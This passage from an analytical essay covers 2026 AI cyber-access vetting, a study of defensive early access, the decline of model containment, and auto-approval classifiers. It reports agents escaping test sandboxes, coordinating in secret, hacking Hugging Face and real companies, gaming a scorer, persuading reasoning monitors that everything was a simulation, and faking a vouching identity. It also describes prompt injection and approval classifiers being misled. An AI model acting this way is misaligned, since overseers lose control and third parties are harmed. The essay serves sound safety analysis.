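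Anthropic began selling a model of the same class as Mythos Preview to the public nine weeks after withholding Mythos Preview, whereas OpenAI had taken nine months to release GPT-2 in full. Anthropic could move that quickly because it no longer had to withhold the whole model, only block certain uses of it. The classifiers are therefore the main barrier between most users and the dangerous abilities. Anthropic evidently wanted better ones by November 2026, when it paused general releases of new frontier models until its misuse filters improved.

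### Who gets the less restricted version

The vetting has become more formal since April, when Anthropic simply chose its partners. From 6 October, security professionals could apply for one of three tiers. The rules below come from Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026).

| Tier | Who may apply | What it permits | Main checks | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Responding to attacks, analysing malicious software, checking reported flaws | Government photo ID for individuals, registration details for organisations, a description of the work | Two days |
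| Red Team Access | Organisations only, up to 75 users | Authorised test attacks, writing exploits | Evidence of professional standing, such as certified staff or an accreditation, plus background checks and controls on devices | Two weeks |
| Specialized Access | Organisations only, up to 25 users | Authorised test attacks on systems such as power grids and interbank transfers | Proof of authority to test such systems, and a review in collaboration with the US government | None set |

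Some uses, including extortion and mass destruction of data, are forbidden in every tier. Approval covers work on an organisation's own systems, and a firm needs separate permission to use the models for its clients.

OpenAI's programme, now called Daybreak, works similarly. Individuals go through a government ID check and bank-style identity screening. Since 1 September they have also had to log in with a hardware-backed passkey, which is harder to steal than a password, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. Organisations may have to describe their security skills, their planned work and the account they will use, and OpenAI warns that approval is not automatic.

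These checks are far more thorough than those for LLaMA, where an academic email address was reportedly enough to get access. They establish who someone is and, in the higher tiers, whether that person works in security. They are weaker evidence of what the person intends, and a skilled employee who turns criminal would pass most of them. The companies depend on monitoring to catch such people, so Anthropic generally requires members to let it keep records of their use.

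### What early access achieved

Thomas Mosk, a researcher at Queen Mary University of London, published the first detailed study of Glasswing's effects in November 2026. Software companies normally publish the flaws they repair in a shared international catalogue, which numbers each flaw and usually records who found it. Mosk collected all 176,384 flaws the catalogue recorded between January 2024 and October 2026, plus 720 listed only in China's national database. He also used two lists of flaws that attackers are known to have exploited.

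He compared 13 firms that had Mythos Preview (the twelve launch partners and IBM, which joined in May) with 267 Chinese firms. Anthropic's terms barred Chinese firms from all its models, so none of them could join. But they had Chinese AI models, so the study measures what Mythos Preview added to other AI tools rather than what AI adds to human effort.

The method is known as difference-in-differences. It takes the change at the firms with access and subtracts the change at the firms without it, on the assumption that both groups would otherwise have grown at the same proportional rate. Mosk's main equation is

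$$\log(1+N_{it}) = \alpha_i + \delta_t + \beta\,(\text{Glasswing}_i \times \text{Post}_t) + \varepsilon_{it}$$

Here $N_{it}$ is the number of flaws that firm $i$ published in month $t$, $\alpha_i$ is the firm's usual level, $\delta_t$ is the effect of whatever affected all firms that month, and $\varepsilon_{it}$ is the unexplained remainder. The bracket equals one for a Glasswing firm once it has access and zero otherwise, so $\beta$ measures the extra growth that came with access.

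Mosk estimated $\beta$ at 0.784 for the period from October 2025 to September 2026. Since $e^{0.784}$ is about 2.19, the firms with access published roughly 120% more flaws than they otherwise would have, or about 36 more per firm each month. The number of flaws that could do serious damage rose even more, to about two and a half times its earlier level. When Mosk tested a start date one year earlier, he found no effect, which is some reassurance that the two groups were not already diverging.

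The size of the increase depends heavily on the comparison group, though. The "more than doubled" result is for Glasswing firms relative to Chinese ones. Mosk also compared the Glasswing firms with 26 large firms from outside China, which resemble them more closely. That estimate was 0.339, an increase of about 40%, and it was less certain. This comparison had to end in May because some of the 26 firms may have joined in the June expansion. The effect seems to have grown over the summer, so the shorter period may partly explain the smaller figure.

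It is also unclear how much of the rise came from the firms' own use of the model. Flaws demonstrably found by staff rose from about 4 a month at the average firm to 32, but this accounts for only about a third of the increase. Reports from outsiders roughly tripled, mostly because of people the catalogue had not credited in 2024. Some of these reports may have come from Anthropic or from other partners scanning shared code. Others probably came from people using public AI tools, and those can't be credited to Glasswing.

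**Attacks.** Mosk found no sign that the increase in disclosures made attacks worse, even though publishing a flaw tells attackers where to look. Before the launch, attackers exploited 1.4% of the Glasswing firms' flaws within a month of publication. After it, that share fell by about two thirds relative to Chinese firms. The share fell because the firms published many more flaws that attackers did not use. Both before and after the launch, the firms had about 6.5 flaws a month that attackers exploited within three months.

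Mosk calls the decline suggestive rather than established, and the counts are small. In the main comparison period, attackers exploited only eight of the Chinese firms' flaws within three months of publication. The data can rule out a doubling of attacks on Glasswing firms but not a moderate rise or fall. The number of *zero-days*, flaws that attackers were already using when they became public, did not fall. If the programme is preventing attacks by finding flaws first, the effect may take longer to show, because attackers had probably prepared many of the mid-2026 zero-days before April.

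**Outside researchers.** Many companies pay independent researchers for each flaw they report. After Glasswing launched, these researchers had to compete with companies that had a better tool, Mythos Preview. Mosk followed 7,237 of the researchers. Those who had worked only on Glasswing firms' software reported 57% fewer flaws there after the launch, and about two and a half times as many in the software of other firms outside China. They were as likely as before to be active in a given month. The search for flaws therefore spread to companies without Mythos Preview, a benefit the programme's designers had not advertised. The numbers are small, however. For a researcher who did most of their work on Glasswing software, the drop amounts to about one flaw every two years, and part of it may continue an earlier trend.

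The 13 firms Anthropic chose are American and unusually large and well staffed in security, so they might have pulled ahead in 2026 with any good AI tool. When Mosk allowed for this by giving the Glasswing firms their own rising trend, he still estimated roughly a doubling. He could not correct for every difference between them and the Chinese firms, which publish far fewer flaws and must follow stricter disclosure rules, but he found no sign that those rules or their enforcement had changed around April.

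The number of published flaws is also an imperfect measure of safety. Among the reports Mosk could track, the firms fixed flaws as quickly as before. But a large backlog may be waiting for repair, because his estimate implies about 470 extra disclosures a month across all 13 firms, while Anthropic's partners had found over 10,000 serious flaws in roughly the first month and had not yet disclosed most of them. A fix also protects only the people who install it, and the study does not measure how many do.

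The evidence for restricting access has another gap. Mosk measured what happened when defenders got the model, but he could not measure what would have happened if everyone had got it at once, because nobody tried that. His results support giving defenders powerful tools early, but they support keeping those tools from the public only to the extent that attackers would have used them.

### The costs of restriction

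The policy first harms the people it excludes. Independent researchers had no access to Mythos Preview under Glasswing. Since October they have been able to apply for Anthropic's lowest tier, but the tier that permits writing exploits is open only to organisations. Price is another barrier, which Anthropic and OpenAI have both tried to lower. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* announced $35 million in credits for groups that help to secure open-source software, and after attacks on American water systems OpenAI offered the affected states and utilities up to $1 million in credits.

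Subsidies do not help companies in China or Russia, because those companies are excluded. Mosk compares the exclusion to an export control set by a private firm. One argument for it is security, since Anthropic had named both countries among the sources of state-sponsored attacks. But flaws in Chinese products also harm users outside China. The flaws that attackers exploit are mostly in routers and cameras, which people in many countries own and which criminals link into large networks of infected devices.

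The policy can also work only for a limited time, because other developers catch up. Mosk reports that the UK AI Security Institute judged two leading Chinese open-weight models, DeepSeek V4 and GLM-5.2, to perform on hacking tasks like American models released four to seven months earlier. If the same lag applies from April, an open-weight equivalent of Mythos Preview would arrive between August and November 2026. This projection is rough and may be too early, because Mythos Preview was a larger jump than usual. GLM-5.2, released in June, scored 21.4 on an exploit-writing test on which Mythos Preview scored 57.2. Anthropic forecast in June that many other companies would have comparable models within 6 to 12 months and might release them without safeguards.

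On either estimate, restricting access delays attackers by months. OpenAI's restriction of GPT-2 gained about six months, and little depended on how people used them. In 2026, the value of the delay depends on how much of their software vendors repair, and how many users install the repairs, before an equivalent model is free to download. After that, vetting customers doesn't stop attackers who run the open model on their own machines. Vetting can still keep the newest abilities from attackers for a while, so a developer that relies on restriction has to repeat the process with each large advance.

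Meanwhile, the safeguards on public models get in the way of defenders. In August, Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many defenders were meeting high refusal rates across the leading models. Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform that OpenAI's agents broke into in July 2026, reported the same problem. Anthropic said its classifiers step in during under 5% of Fable 5 sessions, but that is an average over all users, and someone who analyses malicious software all day will trigger them far more often. When OpenAI announced Astra, it warned that its checks might slow or stop legitimate security work, as well as some tasks with no obvious connection to security.

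The two-version arrangement is supposed to solve this, since a defender who meets refusals can apply for the less restricted model. It works best for people who know in advance that they will need it. Anthropic aims to decide on applications for its lowest tier within two days and for the next tier within two weeks, and says that high demand is delaying decisions on the latter. These waits are reasonable for a firm that tests security for a living, but long for a hospital or small software company that has just discovered an intruder and never had a reason to apply before.

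## Keeping AI systems off the internet

The early writers relied on containment to limit what a model could reach, since vetting its users would not do that. AI companies later abandoned containment more completely than vetting. In 2021 OpenAI let a model search the web and follow links. By 2026 OpenAI and Meta were selling agents that worked through their users' accounts. Developers still assumed they would isolate a model while testing it for dangerous abilities, but in 2026 four of them disclosed that this isolation had failed.

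### Safe but useless

Yudkowsky and Soares set out the classic argument against containment on the website of If Anyone Builds It. An AI whose computers are buried in a dozen metres of concrete will hurt nobody, but it won't cure cancer either. Its owners built it because they want something from it, and anything they get from it is a way for the AI to affect the world. If the AI is allowed to talk only to one person, Alice, and she builds the technology it describes without fully understanding it, the AI is acting through her and doesn't need to trick her into letting it out.

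This argument combines a forecast that owners will open a channel with a claim that any channel wide enough to be useful is wide enough to be dangerous. The second claim is convincing for an AI far cleverer than the people overseeing it. With a weaker system, people can check much of the output, so a narrow channel may be both useful and fairly safe. Although the argument shows that total isolation is worthless, it doesn't show that each further connection is worth its risk.

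Holden Karnofsky, a founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, thought there was a way round the problem. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute* (2012), a critique of Yudkowsky's organisation, he distinguished tools from agents. Both calculate which action would maximise some quantity, given a set of data. An agent then carries out that action, whereas a tool shows the user the action, its likely results and other actions that would also score well. His example was Google Maps, which works out a route but doesn't drive the car. Karnofsky thought most software worked this way and that a very capable AI could too, which would let it read anything without taking any action itself.

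The pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen replied in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that people would face pressure to turn tools into agents. His economic argument was that a tool has to wait for a person, who is slow and has to be paid, so in a business like high-speed trading, a firm using an agent would beat one using a tool.

He also argued that agents would be more intelligent. A system that can choose which data to look at, which experiment to run, when to stop calculating and which other programs to call will learn more than one that passively works through whatever it receives. Even a developer who only wants good answers therefore has a reason to build an agent. Rules that bind all competitors could relieve the economic pressure, but they wouldn't remove this reason.

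### WebGPT and the argument about it

In December 2021, OpenAI built a system of this kind called WebGPT, a version of GPT-3 that answered questions using a text-only web browser. It could search, follow links, scroll and copy passages, and it then wrote an answer with citations. OpenAI trained it to imitate people doing the same task, then to produce answers that people preferred. On one set of questions, people preferred its best answers to those of its human demonstrators 56% of the time. WebGPT was still a tool in Karnofsky's sense because it only gave answers, but it chose its own steps in finding them.

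On the web, WebGPT could only send queries to Bing and follow existing links. OpenAI acknowledged that even following links can have side effects. On a badly designed website, for example, opening a link can delete a file. OpenAI judged the model far from capable of exploiting such effects dangerously, but said that the risk would grow as models became more capable and that it was working on internal safeguards.

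Some AI safety researchers thought OpenAI had broken their most basic rule by training a model on the live web. They agreed that connecting GPT-3 to the internet was not dangerous, but they objected to the direction OpenAI was taking. The training used reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a high score, and the critics expected it to reward agent-like behaviour in a place where actions have permanent effects and supervision is hard. They also worried about precedent, because several plans for making AI safe involved confining systems that nobody fully trusted, and a leading company was treating confinement as not worth the trouble.

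The defenders, some of whom also worked on AI safety, answered that the risk was negligible and that the rule was a poor one:

- The more capable a model is, the less access it needs to do harm. Restrictions therefore have to be severe before they help much, and severe restrictions are expensive.
- Most of the danger comes from how intelligent a model is. A developer that cuts off the web will make up the loss with a cleverer model, which is a bad trade.
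- If a weak model misbehaves on the web, people learn something at almost no cost.
- A company that relies on a box to hold a hostile AI is already in serious trouble, because one leak would be catastrophic.

The critics replied that partial restrictions do help, if only by making it harder for a model to learn about the outside world and how to manipulate people. They also denied that the cost was high, since hardly anyone else was doing such work. (Facebook's AI lab had connected a chatbot to a search engine about six months earlier, but that chatbot only received documents and could not browse.)

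WebGPT's defenders were right that it posed little immediate danger, and their opponents had conceded this. The two sides disagreed instead about whether a precaution is worth keeping before it is needed, so that it will be in place later. One defender had told the WebGPT team early on that the case for danger was very weak, and believed that the project would probably not have gone ahead if anyone had made a strong case.

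That exchange is relevant to another explanation of why containment lapsed, which blames the people who worried most about AI. In this account, optimists proposed putting dangerous AI in a box, safety advocates convinced them that a superintelligence would get out, and the optimists concluded that boxing wasn't worth the trouble. Nobody then campaigned for it as a temporary measure for weaker systems. One person who favoured boxing recalled proposing an AI trained on data that left out humans and computers. Its owners would keep it in isolation and sell the games and artwork it made. Worried researchers told him that the plan would fail against a far superhuman AI. Months later, they found it reasonable compared with what companies were doing.

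The account is partly true. Chalmers and Bostrom had both published recommendations to confine early systems, but someone at OpenAI who was well placed to object didn't think the rule was worth defending. However, a campaign probably would not have held back Microsoft and OpenAI for long once they could sell a connected chatbot. One proponent of the account wondered whether such products would have been delayed by a year or two, or indefinitely, but conceded that nobody can know.

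### From search results to people's accounts

In February 2023 Microsoft released Bing Chat, which ran on an early version of OpenAI's GPT-4, to members of the public on a waiting list. They could now have a powerful model search the live web and answer from what it found. Some users received threats and declarations of love from it. Microsoft's assessment was about what the chatbot might say. The company said that very long conversations could confuse the model, limited each one to five exchanges, and argued that it could improve such a new product only by letting people use it.

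Connecting models to the web also exposed them to *prompt injection*, in which a model follows instructions that a stranger has put in the material it is reading. Kai Greshake and colleagues showed in *Not what you've signed up for* (2023) that text hidden on a web page could redirect Bing Chat while someone was using it to read that page. Karnofsky's tool was supposed to be safe because it only read things, but whoever writes a page can influence the language model that reads it.

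OpenAI went further in March 2023 with ChatGPT plugins, which let the model use other companies' services to do things like order groceries or book a table. The announcement said that testers had found that plugins without safeguards could send fraudulent emails or bypass safety restrictions, and that mistaken or misaligned actions could now do more damage. OpenAI first released plugins to a small group of users. Its own browsing plugin could still only retrieve pages, as WebGPT had, and its plugin for running code had no internet connection. Within days, hobbyists had built Auto-GPT, which ran GPT-4 in a loop so that it set its own next task. OpenAI's limits on web use applied only to its own product, so customers could connect the model to whatever they liked.

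In October 2024, Anthropic let Claude use a whole computer. The model could look at the screen, move the cursor, click and type, so it could use any program or website a person could. Anthropic judged that the model still needed only the ordinary precautions in its safety framework, and that it was better to introduce the ability while models were weak than to add it later to a strong one. It warned about prompt injection and advised developers to run the system on an isolated machine. Anthropic had also kept Claude off the internet while training it to use a computer, a precaution that critics had attacked OpenAI for not taking with WebGPT.

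OpenAI's Operator followed in January 2025, using a browser that ran on OpenAI's own machines. The company sorted the dangers by whether they came from the user, the model or the website. Its safeguards relied partly on having Operator ask the user for approval before important steps such as purchases.

Even then, OpenAI sometimes left internet access off by default. When its programming agent Codex gained access in June 2025, users had to switch it on and could restrict it to a list of approved sites, according to Willison's *Codex agent internet access*. OpenAI warned of prompt injection, stolen code and malicious software. Willison thought the approach sensible, but pointed out that any of the 71 sites on the default list might offer a way to smuggle data out.

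Personal agents came next. Meta's Muse had more than 10 million accounts in the United States and Canada within about six weeks, according to CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026). OpenAI launched its own agents, called Dots, for its higher-paying subscribers in September 2026 and extended them to people paying $20 a month in December. Fortune's *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (2026) describes Dots that browse, send email and buy things on their own initiative, using any accounts the user has connected. Operator had started with a separate browser and a task a user had just given it, whereas a Dot may start with access to its owner's inbox and no particular request.

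Developers compared each new connection with what models could already do, much as OpenAI had compared each size of GPT-2 with the last, so each step looked modest. They usually named real dangers and added some protection. Nobody had to decide all at once whether an AI system should be able to act on the open internet on a stranger's behalf.

### The tests that should have been isolated

Developers made an exception for dangerous tests. To learn how good a model is at hacking, they remove the safeguards that would make it refuse, tell it to break into something, and run it in a *sandbox*, an environment that restricts what the programs inside it can affect. The case for containment seemed overwhelming in these tests, and it had little downside because nobody needed the model to do useful work for a customer.

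On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported that an autonomous AI system had broken into part of the platform. Hugging Face did not know which model was responsible or who was running it. Five days later OpenAI (2026) announced that two of its models were responsible, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research model that it had never meant to release. They had been taking a test called ExploitGym, in which a model has to break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden string of characters, the *flag*, as proof.

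OpenAI had meant to keep the agents off the internet and, in this test, apart from one another. But the agents needed to install software to do their work, so the sandbox was not completely closed. Even in the laboratory, a completely isolated AI would have been safe but useless.

The trouble began two months earlier, during training. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a supposedly isolated agent first messaged others on 12 May, and the first unauthorised internet access through the route they shared came on 26 May. An internal team noticed both behaviours in late May. On 27 June a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run in which agents were using a shared internal system as a message board. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the run, according to OpenAI's accompanying technical report.

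On 4 July, the agents' activity knocked out the system they were using. OpenAI repaired it, closed the routes it knew about and resumed its hacking tests on 7 July. By the next day, agents were back on the internet. They broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July, but OpenAI did not connect its own tests with that attack until an alert on 19 July prompted it to. About eight weeks passed between the first successful escape and an effective response. For most of that time, somebody at the company had seen part of the problem, but the managers who handled the July outage did not understand what the messages between agents meant.

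The agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, obtained passwords and other credentials, read some internal data and copied four private collections of code. They also used strangers' accounts on four other services and gained full control of a group of OpenAI's research computers. OpenAI found no effect on its customers' data. Hugging Face found no tampering with the models and datasets that its users download. Such tampering could have spread the damage much further. Hugging Face had to rebuild the compromised machines, replace its credentials and call in outside investigators.

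OpenAI also invited two people from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and one from the safety organisation Redwood Research to study the agents' behaviour. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. Many had impossible tasks, because the flaw they were supposed to exploit could not be exploited. Hundreds ended up working on shared projects, some of which a single agent handed out.

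Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked. OpenAI had first said that the models were after the test's solutions, but within hours of finding one another, the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task. They expected the scorer to reject a flag obtained by cheating. OpenAI's scorer made no such check, so the agents could have submitted the flag days earlier and passed.

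The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and looked almost entirely at events from 7 to 13 July. The earlier episodes in training, the takeover of OpenAI's own computers and the quality of the company's response were outside their remit, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from what they published. They also had so much material that they had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which they described as often unreliable. Their numbers are good evidence about what happened on the message board, but they can't be used to check OpenAI's account of why it took so long to notice.

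Agents in separate sandboxes had left instructions on the message board that changed what other agents did. Matthew Green, a cryptographer quoted in Willison (2026), warned that if personal agents such as Muse could influence each other in the same way through email or shared documents, the conditions would exist for a computer worm to spread.

### One testing firm, four developers

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of the 141,006 test runs reviewed, spanning three incidents, Claude had broken into real organisations. Unlike OpenAI's agents, Claude had not needed to defeat any barrier, because a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside firm that built the tests, had left the internet connection open. Claude had been told in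 its instructions that there was no connection.

In the first incident, a made-up target had the same name as a real company. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company in four runs and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. In the second, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public repository. It stayed there for about an hour, and 15 real systems installed it. One belonged to a security firm, whose credentials Claude then used to gain further access. In the third, an unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company before it concluded that the company was real and stopped.

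The earliest of these runs took place in April, and Anthropic found them in late July. Neither of the two victims it had managed to reach by then had noticed anything. In August Anthropic discovered a case the review had missed, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into third-party systems in January. It then searched about 481 million records, used Claude to read the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found nothing else as serious.

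Other developers had also used Irregular. Meta disclosed on 5 August that a model had got online during a test and exploited a flaw in another company's service (The Star, *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing*, 2026). Meta said the model got online because Irregular had misconfigured the test. It said little about the damage, but Mann's *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* cited a person familiar with the matter, who said the model, Muse Spark 1.1, had changed the victim's internal systems. OpenAI reported an Irregular test in which its model attacked a real website that shared a name with a fictional one.

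In a similar case, Google's Gemini model entered three companies' systems in May, in one instance because the invented target again shared a real company's name. Google knew by July but said nothing publicly until the *Wall Street Journal* asked about it in September. According to Eastern Eye's *How did Google’s Gemini end up hacking three real companies?*, Google told reporters that the intrusions had done no harm, that Gemini had stopped each time it realised the company was real, and that the behaviour was not misalignment. The affected companies might have wanted Google to tell the industry sooner, since an announcement in July would have helped other customers of Irregular know where to look.

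Not all tests kept models off the internet. The UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave models internet access in some of its hacking tests between 25 and 28 July, beginning four days after OpenAI's announcement. In 19 of 122 test runs, agents took unsanctioned action on the live internet, some of it against real people. The most persistent agent, running on Mythos 5, tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented a second person to vouch for it. The institute believes none of the attempts succeeded.

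More cases surfaced in the autumn, and Willison collected them. Some of OpenAI's agents had been training on web research, with internet access that was supposed to be controlled. They discovered they could edit public wikis and spent weeks exchanging thousands of messages through them. Wikimedia, which runs Wikipedia, searched its sites and found test edits going back to 12 May, along with failed attempts to exploit a note-taking tool.

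The Hugging Face attack comes close to what WebGPT's critics had feared. The trouble began in training, on the live web, with permissions that somebody had considered limited, and OpenAI had written in 2021 that the risk from side effects would grow. Restricting access was therefore more necessary than WebGPT's defenders had allowed. The attack also supports the defenders in part, because restricting access proved harder than the critics had hoped. In many of the runs that led to the attack, OpenAI had withheld internet access, and capable models found a way to get it anyway.

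### Bad sandboxes or bad models

There are two competing explanations for these incidents. One is that people built poor test environments and the models did roughly what they were told, in which case better engineering should solve most of the problem. The other is that the models pursued their tasks in ways that made containment necessary in the first place, in which case a better sandbox only hides the problem until containment fails again.

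In July, Anthropic initially described its incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, since Claude had been told to attack and falsely assured that nothing was real. Huo (2026), reporting for NPR, likewise attributed Meta's case to human error. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* blamed the supply chain, because a single contractor had built all four tests in which Claude went wrong.

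OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in ExploitGym, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among those 198. OpenAI had given the agents impossible tasks and no good way to give up. It also wasn't using its systems for monitoring the models' written reasoning during these tests. When OpenAI later ran the current version of those systems on the records, it calculated that they would have raised the alarm more than a day before the break-in. ChatGPT's ordinary instructions and software could reduce the models' tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold.

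But a bad sandbox explains only how a model reached the internet, not what it did there. OpenAI's agents had not been falsely told that Hugging Face was part of the exercise. One wrote that the attack was "arguably unauthorized" and carried on. Others in the same conditions read the message board, called the hacking unethical and refused to take part, so the conditions did not force the agents to attack. OpenAI also found that this general kind of cheating had become more common during a training run in which some of it had earned rewards. Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* lists the mitigating facts but rejects the defence that the AI was only doing what it was told, pointing out that the classic stories of misaligned AI are about machines that do exactly what they are told.

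The most telling evidence is Anthropic's revision of its own July account. In September it reported experiments in which researchers restarted Mythos 5 partway through the incident and edited what it saw to make it clearer that the surroundings were real. The model acknowledged a greater chance of doing harm but mostly attacked anyway, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Fresh copies of Mythos 5 that saw the same computer output without the preceding history were much more likely to recognise that the system was real. Anthropic concluded that the model's reasoning had been biased towards whatever let it continue, and that the July account had relied too much on what Claude said it believed.

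When Anthropic reran the research model that had stopped, starting from points in the same incident, it usually kept attacking, which makes the original stop less reassuring. Google's defence of Gemini relies on three occasions when the model stopped, but no one has published a comparable test of Gemini.

The second explanation therefore fits OpenAI's agents and Mythos 5 better. It is weaker for Opus 4.7, which identified its target as a real company but treated it as part of the exercise. Opus 4.7 also attacked much less often when researchers added clues that the attack was unauthorised. There is no evidence of a grand ambition in any of these cases. Anthropic found no goal beyond the assigned exercise, and OpenAI's agents were trying to get a passing score. In Harvard Gazette's *When AI goes rogue*, James Mickens, a computer scientist at Harvard, blamed both the technology and the people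 overseeing it. He recalled that as late as 2025 some people had dismissed his group's work on stronger sandboxes as a defence against science fiction.

Containment has since come back for this purpose. OpenAI now isolates its riskier tests more strictly, restricts their internet access and requires monitoring of the models' reasoning. For the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Anthropic has set security requirements for outside firms that test unreleased models without safeguards. It also checked whether its newer monitoring would have caught the incidents it had studied in depth. The live monitors, which can block an action, reliably caught them. The monitors that review a model's reasoning afterwards missed the Mythos 5 case because they accepted the model's argument that everything was a simulation.

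## Human approval of each action

Human approval limits what an AI system does with the access that isolation leaves it. The early texts had warned that approval would be too slow to be practical. Programmers were the first large group to find out whether this was true, because they were the first to use agents on a large scale.

### From suggestions to actions

Early coding assistants, such as GitHub Copilot, made their suggestions easy to check. The assistant proposed the next few lines as the programmer typed, and the programmer accepted them with a keystroke or ignored them. An accepted suggestion did nothing until someone ran the code, so the programmer had a second chance to catch a mistake.

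A coding agent runs commands as well as writing code. Anthropic's agent, Claude Code, works on the programmer's own computer. A command to delete a folder takes effect at once, so approval has to come before the command runs. According to *How we contain Claude across products*, Claude Code could at first read files freely but had to ask before it changed a file, ran a command or used the network. Anthropic thought this would work because most users were developers, who could understand the commands they were approving.

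Within weeks, Anthropic saw signs of *approval fatigue*, in which people paid less attention to each prompt as they saw more of them. The prompts also slowed the work down. Anthropic let a few harmless commands, such as one that displays a file, run without approval. *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) describes the sandbox Anthropic added in October 2025, where the agent could work without asking as long as it kept to certain folders and approved internet addresses. In Anthropic's own use, this cut the number of prompts by 84%. The sandbox limits damage even when nobody is paying attention, so it partly replaced human approval as a safeguard.

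Users were also relaxing the precaution themselves. They could write *allow-rules*, which let chosen commands run without a prompt. By June 2026 almost half of command-line users of Claude Code had written one, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Many of the rules were very broad: 5% allowed any command, and another 43% allowed any program in a language such as Python, which has nearly the same effect. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips the prompts, although Anthropic had named the setting "dangerously skip permissions".

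On 24 March 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* announced a mode in which another AI model decides whether an action may go ahead. The mode became the default on 14 August for new Claude Code sessions on individual and team plans, and in October Anthropic said it would extend the default to most of its Claude apps. OpenAI's Codex has a similar mode called Auto-review and a Full Access mode.

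Anthropic gave both safety and convenience as reasons for the change. Users tired of approval prompts approve actions without reading them, and some turn the prompts off. Anthropic also said that under the old default, "you can't kick off a large task and walk away". Newer models could work for hours unattended, but customers benefited little from this if they had to stay to approve each action. Anthropic reported that business customers using auto mode submitted about 25% more code changes, though the people who adopted it may already have been more active programmers.

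### A model as the approver

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a mode in which the agent can read files and edit those in its project without any check, since the programmer can review the edits later. Most other actions go to a classifier, which first makes a quick decision that errs towards blocking. If that decision is to block, the classifier reasons through the case before making a final decision. A blocked agent looks for a safer method, and after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session it has to ask the user.

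The classifier receives the user's requests and the agent's next action. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that they can't lead the classifier to a bad decision. This precaution seems wise after the Mythos 5 incident, in which the model's reasoning misled the monitors that read it.

Anthropic tuned the classifier mainly to catch mistakes and excessive initiative. In one case from its internal records, a user asked Claude to "clean up old branches", meaning old lines of development in a code project. Claude started deleting branches on the shared server, though the user may have meant only those on their own machine.

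In March the classifier wrongly blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions, but it let through 17% of the overeager actions in a set from real sessions, or about nine of only 52. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but treated something the user said as permission. Anthropic conceded that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for anyone who reviews every action carefully. How much safety people lose by switching to it therefore depends on how carefully they reviewed actions before.

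### What the approval figures show

Anthropic reported in March 2026 that users approve 93% of prompts, and in August it reported 97%. It took the second figure as a sign that many people click by reflex, and pointed out that users reject 39% of the plans Claude shows them for approval.

The comparison suggests that people read plans. It is weaker evidence that they don't read prompts, because a plan can be wrong in many ways, while most commands are routine and deserve approval. If one prompt in a thousand is dangerous, a user who catches every dangerous command and a user who catches none could have approval rates only a tenth of a percentage point apart. An overall approval rate therefore can't show what share of dangerous commands people catch, which we need to know to judge the precaution.

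Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) examined how users' habits differ with experience. Users with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically in roughly 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for users with about 750 sessions. More experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in around 9% of turns (a turn is the stretch between Claude starting work and stopping), compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions.

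In Anthropic's interpretation, people move from approving steps to supervising the work. New users can refuse a step before the agent takes it, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and intervene when it goes wrong. The company concluded that rules requiring people to approve every action would create friction "without necessarily producing safety benefits". Anthropic has a commercial interest in that conclusion because it sells agents, but the conclusion may still be right.

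Growing complacency could produce the same numbers. People who have stopped reading prompts would switch them off, and would then have to interrupt the agent to correct it. Most of the common reasons for interrupting had little to do with danger. In 32% of interruptions the user supplied missing technical information or a correction, and in 17% Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. A user can interrupt often for these reasons and still miss a command that leaks a password.

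Experience may not have changed people's behaviour, either. The data cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone with 750 sessions by the time of the study had averaged about five a day or more. These heavy users may have been more trusting from the start. Anthropic suggests that experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more correction, and that new users approve each step partly because the product requires it by default.

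The charitable interpretation would be stronger if people watched more closely when more was at stake. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes one engineer who does. He uses auto mode for all his own code, often with three or four sessions running at once, but goes back to approving each step when Claude reviews a colleague's work on his behalf. However, he is only one satisfied customer, and the account is promotional material. Across Anthropic's API customers, people appeared to be less involved in the work that is hardest to check. Some human involvement was apparent in 87% of the agent's actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones, such as searching for unknown security flaws. Complexity is not the same as risk, though, and Claude judged that only 0.8% of all the actions were irreversible.

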